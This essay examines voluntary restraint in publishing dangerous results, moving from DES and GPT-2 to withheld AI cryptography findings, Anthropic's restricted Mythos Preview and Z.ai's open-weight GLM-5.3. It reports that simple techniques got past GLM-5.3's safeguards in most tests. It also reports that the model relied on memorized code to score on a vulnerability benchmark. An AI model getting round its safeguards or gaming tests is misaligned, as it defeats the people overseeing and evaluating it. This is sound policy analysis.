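Two AI companies are now withholding the kind of result that the NSA worried about in 1982. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use." The agencies did not describe the discoveries but said they posed no immediate and widespread threat. In a statement the next day, NIST (2026), which sets civilian encryption standards, urged organizations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand a quantum computer.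 According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the statement named no algorithm and did not seem to address the secret findings at all.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they were holding back findings (Anthropic 2026). They said researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government and restricted access to the findings, and they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

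(Anthropic did publish a different result on 30 November, about a family of post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that it showed this work to outside cryptographers and the government beforehand. Even so, false claims that RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, had been broken were going around in the two weeks before the papers came out, according to Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.)

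Within two days of the government's announcement, outsiders had a good idea of where the secret weakness might be. The NSA had told its contractors which encryption methods to remove and which were acceptable for now. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used library of encryption software, inferred from the list that somebody had found an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The Columbia computer scientist Steven Bellovin reasoned similarly in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and added that RSA was probably unharmed, because the agency still accepted it with large enough keys. But the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one particular curve was broken. If that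 source had been briefed in confidence, this was a leak. None of this reveals the attack itself, but these readers had official advice to work from, while Flerov had to guess from missing papers. The agency could hardly have warned people about the weakness without hinting at where it was.

It is uncertain how voluntary the silence is. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, quotes two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their research on breaking codes with AI at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it the first look at important findings. Reuters could not find out whether the rules would be binding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief, said publicly that such decisions belong to the government. The arrangement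 resembles the American one of late 1940, when scientists were still withholding papers by choice but officials increasingly took part in the decision.

The secret has to last until people have changed their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing theirs in the first half of 2027, and most other organizations will surely take longer. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Reuters' sources said Anthropic had stopped this research in October, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Taken at face value, those figures would let a Chinese laboratory find the same weaknesses around January, before Anthropic and OpenAI have secured their own systems. It might take longer, since someone still has to set a capable model to work on the right problem. But two companies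 have already found weaknesses independently within a few months of each other, which suggests that a third could too.

### The secrets nobody finds

Merkle also complained in his paper about a secret in DES, the US government's encryption standard. DES depended on tables of numbers called S-boxes, and its designers at IBM had never explained how they chose them. Merkle thought it better to generate such tables at random by a published method.

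IBM stayed silent because its researchers had discovered a powerful general way of attacking ciphers in 1974, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret. Nobody leaked it, but Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two cryptographers in Israel, discovered it independently and published it in 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed that the company had known about it all along. By then Biham and Shamir had used the method against Khafre and Snefru, two of Merkle's three designs, which he had worked on without knowing about an attack that IBM had known about for fifteen years.

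This restraint held for sixteen years, far longer than Szilard's or the flu researchers'. Historians know about it only because Biham and Shamir made the same discovery and a participant then chose to talk. If they had worked on something else, IBM's choice of tables might still look arbitrary. British government codebreakers invented public-key cryptography, a way of sending secret messages without first sharing a key, in the early 1970s. They were bound by law to secrecy and kept their invention hidden until 1997.

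A list of known cases is therefore a biased sample. Suppose scientists have made 40 agreements to withhold something, and 20 held and 20 failed. A failure usually ends in a publication and a quarrel, so historians might find 18 of the failures but only 2 of the successes. They would conclude that such agreements hold 10% of the time, when the true rate is 50%.

The bias runs in more than one direction. Berg's pause is famous partly because it worked, and its organizers announced it in print. Some secrets have also lasted only because they were not worth finding, and a researcher who hides a mistaken result can keep it hidden forever without protecting anyone. No one can correct for these effects precisely, because no one knows how many cases remain hidden. The known cases are much better evidence of how agreements break than of how often they break. Historians know about the experiment that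 Berg dropped in 1971 because he became the leading figure in the debate that followed. They would not know about a biologist who dropped a similar experiment that year and never mentioned it.

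## Withheld AI models that others matched, copied or leaked

AI companies that withhold a model usually announce it and often list what it can do. Their restraint is therefore easier to study than IBM's silence about its cipher tables, but rivals also learn from the announcement what to aim for.

### Three early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam, fake news and impersonations, so it published only a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It planned to release larger versions in stages while researchers watched for misuse.

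Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, rebuilt the full GPT-2 model on his own and said in June that he would release it on 1 July. Staff at OpenAI and other researchers talked to him, and within about a week he changed his mind. He still doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he now thought AI developers should get used to holding back when colleagues raise a concern, before somebody builds a truly dangerous model. His version turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.

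In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their replica of GPT-2. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. They argued that if they could rebuild GPT-2, so could people with bad intentions, and that researchers needed such a model to learn how to detect machine-written text. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

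Leahy's case suggests that a direct request can persuade a stranger who already has the result to withhold it. But Gokaslan and Cohen, who judged the danger differently, released a full-sized copy only about seven weeks after the date Leahy had planned to release his. Leahy's own restraint did not last long either. In 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open version of OpenAI's next model, GPT-3.

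In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, and at first admitted only a limited number of people from a waiting list. In May Google announced a similar model, Imagen, but released neither the weights nor a public demonstration, partly because it feared misuse. In August Stability AI, a London start-up, released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator it had developed with academic researchers. Stability's founder said the computing cost about $600,000. About five weeks after the release, OpenAI dropped its waiting list.

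Some of the feared harm did follow. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who generally defends open-weight models, writes in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* on Interconnects that open image models are well past a red line because they let people make deepfakes of others without their consent.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. A week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the files spread through file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not get the files back. OpenAI had avoided this risk with DALL·E 2 by not giving out the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates the open release of the next version, Llama 2, to July 2023.

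| Withheld model | Announced | Weights of it or a rival's model public | Delay | Who released them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 22 August 2019 | 189 days | Outsiders |
| DALL·E 2 | 6 April 2022 | 22 August 2022 | 138 days | Outsider |
| Imagen | 23 May 2022 | 22 August 2022 | 91 days | Outsider |
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 3 March 2023 | 7 days | Probably a leaker |

Gokaslan, Cohen and Stability AI knew that other developers were withholding models, and why, but had not promised to do the same. In 2022 there was no agreement for Stability AI to join, since OpenAI and Google had each decided independently to withhold their models. The LLaMA case is less certain because nobody has publicly identified the person who posted the link. An approved researcher may have leaked the files, or someone else may have stolen them.

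### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected companies and other defenders access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Under this arrangement, called Project Glasswing, it offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model to look for weaknesses in important software. Anthropic never releases its weights, but this time it also withheld the access it usually gives ordinary customers.

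To break into a computer, an attacker has to find a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that makes misuse possible, and then build an exploit, which takes advantage of it. Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to build exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and combine these into a complete one. That ability was one of the company's main reasons for not offering the model to everyone.

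Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give trusted defenders a head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company expected many other models to gain the same ability soon because AI was improving so fast. The restriction's success therefore depended on how long the head start lasted and what the defenders did with it.

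Some skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as good on many tests and its release had caused no disaster. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of test tasks, most of them on building exploits, into a single scale and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

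According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked equal partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the older tests were also so easy for both models that their scores bunched near the maximum. On newer and harder tests, the version Anthropic gave its partners was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

### GLM-5.3

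The Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. A few selected partners got access first. The two weeks were due to end on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview.

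Z.ai states in *GLM-5.3*, its own description of the model, that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2, which it had released in June. All the improvement came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The company wrote that the model's skill at hacking "developed faster than we expected."

A developer can also copy some of a rival's progress through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of the rival's model. Lambert thinks this helps open-weight models somewhat, but not necessarily by much. Anthropic made Mythos Preview's answers harder to collect by limiting access to a small group, but Z.ai could still have distilled American models that were on general sale.

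Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their analysis of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. They concluded that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives their figures and compares them with results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.

| Test and tester | GLM-5.3 | American model |
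|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Exploits for open-source programs, Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| ExploitBench, CAISI | 61.1% | Best American score: 100% |
| ExploitGym, CAISI | 9.4% | Best American score: 44.4% |

ExploitBench contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages, so 410 attempts is ten per vulnerability. GLM-5.3 succeeded 12 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 14 percent, a gap that chance might explain.

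Anthropic's other test had 100 tasks, in which the model had to take full control of an open-source program. Here too the gap could easily be due to chance, because a model with a true success rate of 6 percent would score 4 or less more than a quarter of the time. But GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February, both scored zero. A model with a true rate of 4 percent would score zero less than 2 percent of the time, so GLM-5.3 had almost certainly improved on GLM-5.2.

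CAISI's results make GLM-5.3 look much weaker than Anthropic's do, partly because CAISI counted differently. It took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models of September, which had improved since April, and put it about four months behind them. That comparison is better for judging who leads the field, but Anthropic's is better for judging how long the restriction on Mythos Preview kept its abilities from the public.

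In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 matched the newest American models at finding vulnerabilities but not at exploiting them. It scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. Even if every attempt at those three had succeeded, its success rate per attempt would have been only 23 percent. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed 29.2 percent of its attempts at the same benchmark. If the scenarios had not changed between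 the two tests, GLM-5.3 was further behind Mythos Preview at long attacks than Anthropic's figures for single exploits suggest.

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find vulnerabilities that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 percent of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model used code memorized from training, which let it compare the altered program with the original. This would not work on private software that was not in its training data. Irregular had observed the same behavior in closed models, so the finding casts more doubt on the tests than on GLM-5.3's ranking against those models.

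Anthropic's researchers also tested the models on more realistic work. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. In another trial, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack in eight hours for $20.40.

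American models with similar skills were also in use by then, but their developers controlled the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, and never got past those of the Claude models. CAISI had noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

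### Measuring the lag

The *lag* is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and an open-weight model reaching it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the lag for Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits was a little under five months. Other researchers have measured the lag across many models.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from some that a data analyst might manage to some that take an expert with ten years' experience. It then compared each open-weight model with earlier closed models that had done about as well. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another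 Chinese model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

AISI also ran longer tests on simulated company networks. One is a chain of 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

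It treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and a model may get stuck through poor planning as well as poor hacking. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders. AISI did little to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than it found. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model.

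AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict when an open-weight model would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. But as a rough estimate, if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend for closed models, and open-weight models followed that trend 4 to 7 months behind, they should have needed 11 to 14 months to catch up. If its lead was only three months, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, they should have needed 7 to 10. GLM-5.3 took less than five, at least on Anthropic's tests. Mythos Preview's unusually large lead did not last longer than usual, so a company that restricts its next breakthrough cannot assume that a bigger one will take others longer to match.

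The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the lag in general ability instead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the lag was 177 days.

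These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon released it on 1 December. Raschka's figures for earlier models, measured at release, show no steady trend. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

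Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, so his method leaves out any time a company keeps a model to itself. He points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Under his rule, Mythos Preview would not have counted in April, because the public could not use it.

### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI looked for signs of this work in public records by counting the serious vulnerabilities that 21 well-known organizations recorded each month. In April the total was 142 percent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 percent above. The true rise was probably larger, because discoveries take time to reach the records.

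Epoch AI collected several members' own accounts of their results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as an elite security researcher, though the model found no new kinds of vulnerability. The security company Palo Alto Networks wrote that the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Amazon's cloud division found ways to strengthen some of its most thoroughly tested code.

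Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already checked the code with several other AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than those tools.

Epoch AI therefore doubts that the extra discoveries all came from a better model. Glasswing also brought much money and attention, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities if someone had paid to run them. Mythos Preview's clearer advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could prove a vulnerability was real by building an exploit for it, so its users had less to check by hand. If Epoch AI is right, defenders could have done much of this work without a restricted model, although they might not have started without Anthropic's warning.

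Defenders outside Glasswing could get help finding bugs before GLM-5.3 came out. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that tests within days of GLM-5.2's release on 13 June put it in roughly the same range as Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities. The restriction lasted about two months for this skill and more than twice as long for exploit-building, which worried Anthropic more.

A discovered vulnerability remains dangerous until the maintainers write a fix and users install it. The fix can also show attackers where to look. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3's best-documented skill is turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, which is most useful against people who haven't installed the latest update. The count of 10,000 therefore overstates how much safer the public was by the end of August. Epoch AI expected that if such skills became widely available, defenders would have to fix vulnerabilities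 much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

### Whether the alarm was misplaced

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some people called for limits on open-weight models before one of them caught up. Lambert replied within days that people had also called open-weight models extremely dangerous after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both alarms had passed. He thought the critics should have asked about particular skills instead of treating open-weight models in general as the problem.

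He also thought few people could afford to run a model like Mythos Preview. He guessed it might have around eight trillion parameters and need about a hundred specialized chips, at a cost of roughly $10,000 a day. He thought an open version would give skilled attackers better tools, but would not be "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet."

Lambert also argued that a country that banned open-weight models would lose its influence over them, and another country would build them instead. He said defenders might adapt such models to protect their own software. He objected to relying on one private company to judge the safety of software that the whole world uses, and thought strong open models would help outsiders assess the danger.

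He conceded that the threat from hacking was much more concrete than earlier fears about disinformation or biological weapons, and that it might make some releases morally doubtful. He also expected open-weight models to keep up better in programming than in most fields, because so much code is public, and he suspected that most of the hacking skill came from programming.

The release of GLM-5.3 fit the concessions better than the argument about cost. It came sooner than the six months that Lambert gave as the shortest usual delay. It shares a base model with GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Lambert's guess for Mythos Preview. Running GLM-5.3 still takes data-center hardware, as Vonk notes, but attackers can rent that, and the Chrome attack cost about as much as a restaurant meal.

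Lambert had a better argument about actual harm in early October. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarizes a post in which he observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its weights were released. He thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models.

A month without an attributed attack is weak evidence, because attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no record with its developer. If investigators could trace one in ten serious attacks to the model used, there would be a 59 percent chance that they traced none of five such attacks. A month is also a short time to plan and carry out a major attack.

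Later that month, companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to speak of "Black October." In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, recorded on 25 October, Lambert (2026) and Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong about open-weight models and hacking. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the risks of AI hacking had begun to materialize with these disclosures. He took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now trying to repair the internet.

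Black October does not settle the argument over GLM-5.3. A disclosure often means that a defender found the vulnerability first, and defenders had been using closed models to find vulnerabilities since April. Disclosures would rise if Glasswing were working or if attackers were forcing companies to act. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing which vulnerabilities attackers had already exploited and which models they had used.

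Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, opposes both restrictions like Glasswing's and limits on open weights. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. He adds that skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization without AI, and that they use open-weight models rather than closed ones, where the developer can watch and block them. In his view, a company that restricts its best closed model therefore mostly keeps it from defenders, and should instead offer it widely while monitoring for abuse.

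This argument is strongest for finding vulnerabilities, since a company with a good model can search its own code before anyone else sees it. It is weaker for exploits, because an attacker needs only one serious vulnerability that someone has failed to fix on one machine. Lambert himself asked in April what "will never get fixed," and many old devices no longer receive updates. But Saxe's reasoning implies that if an open-weight model is only months away, each defender left out of a program like Glasswing loses some of the short time available to prepare.

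### Whether Z.ai was a defector

Z.ai was not a defector, because it had no agreement to break. Anthropic had decided on its own to restrict Mythos Preview. OpenAI also limits its most capable hacking models to registered organizations, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but Z.ai had not agreed to follow either company's policy. Its only promise was to wait two weeks, which it did.

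Z.ai was not clearly a refuser either, since there is no sign that anyone asked it to withhold the weights. It knew about Anthropic's decision and argued publicly against restricting access in the same way. If Anthropic's announcement counted as an implicit request to the whole industry, any company could turn all its competitors into refusers just by announcing its own restrictions. Z.ai was a well-informed outsider, much as Joliot was when he sent his first note to *Nature*.

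Z.ai was also more cautious than the word "defector" suggests. It delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and publicly gave safety as the reason. The reporters Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory doing this. Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. It can still enforce these safeguards when customers use the model on Z.ai's computers, but not when they run a downloaded copy. The delay gave some partners two weeks to prepare but did not limit what anyone could do with the model afterwards.

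The two companies also stood to lose different things by withholding a model. Anthropic sells access to its models and never publishes weights, so it gave up some sales for a few months. Z.ai had released the weights of its earlier models, and users expected the same of this one. Withholding them permanently would have meant changing how it competes to follow a policy set by an American rival. Vonk points out that Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 also served Anthropic's commercial interests, since it sells a more expensive product, although the concern may well be genuine.

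A penalty for breaking promises would therefore have had no effect on Z.ai. Someone would have had to approach the company before August with a specific request and a reason to accept it, such as early help securing Chinese software, or a government would have had to forbid the release. According to Vonk, Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test the models that come after GLM-5.3. Such tests could warn defenders earlier, but Z.ai would still decide whether to release the weights unless a government took over that decision.

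## How far the historical cases carry over to model weights

Joliot's second paper and Z.ai's model both came out after a rival laboratory had chosen secrecy, but Joliot published a measurement and Z.ai published a working product. Ord studied the bomb partly for what it might teach people developing AI, and he offers its history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land." He warns that such parallels have limits because AI is not in itself a weapon, the world is not on the brink of total war, and companies may do much of what governments did in the 1940s.

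### A fact or a file

Model weights are easier to keep secret than a fact. The secret in 1939 was short enough to fit in a telegram. Szilard could tell Goldhaber about the neutrons in a letter, and Goldhaber could have told anyone else in conversation. GLM-5.2 consists of 744 billion numbers, which fill 744 gigabytes at one byte each. Nobody can disclose a file that size in conversation, and a company can limit who is able to copy it.

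A leak of model weights does more damage than a leak of scientific findings, because the file is the finished product. Ord puts scientific work at only 8 percent of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, and most of the rest went into industrial plants that no journal article could supply. The bird flu papers fell in between, since a reader needed a laboratory and some skill but no factory.

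Guarding the file also does not stop a rival from training a similar model, though the cost of computing makes that harder. Most people who download a model can use it but cannot build a better one, although a release may teach competitors something about how the developer trained it. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls that early critics of OpenAI's plan to be open had instead expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who had them could run a leading laboratory.

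### What a company gains by releasing

The fear of losing priority, a major reason Szilard's plan failed, is a much smaller obstacle to keeping model weights secret. Joliot had to publish to establish that he was first, whereas an AI company can get the credit by letting outsiders test its model through an API while the weights stay on its own computers.

Companies have different commercial reasons to withhold or release weights. One that sells access to the best model would lose revenue by giving the weights away, so it withholds them whether or not it thinks them dangerous. A company with a slightly weaker model may find openness its best selling point. In a letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), more than a hundred companies and organizations set out the attractions of open weights, which let customers adapt a model to their own work, keep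 their data on their own machines, avoid depending on one supplier, and save the most expensive models for the hardest problems. A physicist who withheld a paper lost the credit for one discovery, whereas a company like Z.ai would give up the main reason many customers choose it. This makes withholding harder for the companies that an agreement most needs.

### Who could release, and whom they fear

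Only two laboratories were counting fission neutrons early in 1939, and only two teams had an airborne H5N1 virus in 2011. The number of AI developers depends on which ones are counted. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as the five largest by computing power. An older Epoch AI count, which runs to about mid-2025, lists 33 models, from 12 developers, that were trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, roughly half of what GPT-4 took. Two of these developers, Aramco and Inflection, barely passed the threshold and used less than a fortieth as much computing as the largest model on the list.

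This count leaves out some of the developers that matter most. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, both leading open-weight models when they appeared, were each trained with only about half the compute needed to reach the 10²⁵ threshold. Alibaba seems to have passed the threshold in September 2025. Adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba brings the count to 15 developers.

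The number of developers with powerful models could grow. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, so others have plenty of chips. It also expects so many models to pass any fixed threshold for training compute that regulators will have to cope with a large number or keep raising the threshold. All of this makes it harder to withhold model weights than it was to withhold fission research in 1939 or bird flu research in 2011.

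The parties also lack a common enemy outside the agreement. American and British physicists could keep quiet in 1940 because both feared Germany. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that his main concern is authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States has, with China the most capable threat. But any agreement on weights would need Chinese companies to join, whereas Szilard's did not need the laboratories in Berlin. Criminals and terrorists threaten both the United States and China, and a similar worry was enough to make flu researchers pause their experiments, but those researchers already knew and worked with one another.

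Rival governments can sometimes produce the same result without an agreement, as Britain and Germany did when each made its fission work secret. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting that access. Seven weeks later, Z.ai's two-week delay on the weights of GLM-5.3 ended. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that President Xi called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a single July speech. Webster thinks Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

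### Editors and announcements

John Tate saw nearly every important American physics paper before it was published. The closest thing to a journal for open-weight models is Hugging Face, which hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary*. If Hugging Face refused a dangerous file, the developer could post it elsewhere the same day and users would value it just as much, whereas a physicist who bypassed the journals lost most of the credit.

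Governments have not filled the gap. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In most cases, only someone at the company that wants to release a model can stop the release. DeepSeek at least now decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights, under a policy it published on 3 December 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

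An outside check may work better earlier, at the stage when NIH now reviews flu experiments. Some developers rent most of their computing power, and a cloud company could set conditions before training starts. A developer with its own chips would avoid those conditions, so the lack of a journal editor's equivalent still makes withholding weights harder.

Announcing a withheld model also gives rivals information. Anthropic could not tell defenders what to prepare for without telling its rivals what Mythos Preview could do, and The Straits Times lists concern about that model among the reasons for Beijing's interest in stricter controls. But the announcement probably revealed less than Hiroshima did. Officials who saw a 10 percent chance of building a bomb soon would change their plans completely once someone else had succeeded. An AI company that is already 90 percent sure of matching its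 rival within a year learns much less from an announcement, though it may find out which skill to work on first.

### How long restraint might last

The waiting-time model gives a rough idea of what an agreement could achieve, based on the number of companies that would publish a dangerous model's weights and the rate at which each would do so. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. Epoch AI's index includes unrestricted releases of weights by at least five companies between July 2025 and April 2026: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI and Z.ai.

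If these five are equally likely to release a model that matches the newest closed one, and the other ten developers keep theirs closed for commercial reasons, an average wait of four months implies that each of the five releases such a model an average of 0.6 times a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a longer lag for hacking, with GLM-5.3 about six to seven months behind closed models. The table shows how the average wait grows under both figures as more companies agree to withhold their models.

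| Companies still willing to release | Average wait, starting from a 4-month lag | Average wait, starting from a 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 months | 6.5 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1 | 20 months | 33 months |

With the shorter lag, persuading the first company gains one month and persuading the fourth gains ten. An organizer who persuades three of the five companies gains six months in total, less than the fourth would add.

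The assumptions probably make these figures too optimistic. Much of the lag is the time the other companies need to catch up, which persuasion does not change. If they need three months to reach the capability and the first release follows a month later on average, an agreement that leaves only one company willing to release gives a lag of eight months instead of 20. New companies can also shorten the lag. If one company is willing to release at the start and another joins it every six months, the lag falls from 20 months to 11.

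The trust model is more encouraging at first sight. A company that makes its money by selling access doesn't need to trust anyone, because it would keep its weights private whatever the others did. In 1939, every laboratory had something to gain by publishing. The calculation under which restraint failed among the six imaginary laboratories therefore applies only to the five companies that might release their weights. If each would lose twice as much by being the only one to withhold as it would gain from joint restraint, it must be about 90 percent sure that each of the other four will withhold before it is worth doing the same. If all 15 developers were tempted to publish, each would need to be 97 percent sure of every other.

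The required levels of trust rise if the secret is worth half as much to a company or if its losses double. They fall to 76 percent for five companies and 92 percent for 15 if the loss is half the gain. Nobody has measured the losses for an AI company. A company whose business depends on open weights may value joint restraint less than the customers it would give up, and then no amount of trust will persuade it to take part.

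### When a few companies refuse

These numbers mostly support the view that voluntary restraint fails without near-unanimity. *Beyond the Binary* describes a problem in AI that Szilard would have recognized, in which one company can publish, after very little testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Everyone had joined the flu agreement, and it held. The American secrecy of 1940 worked because most of the foreign laboratories that mattered had already stopped publishing.

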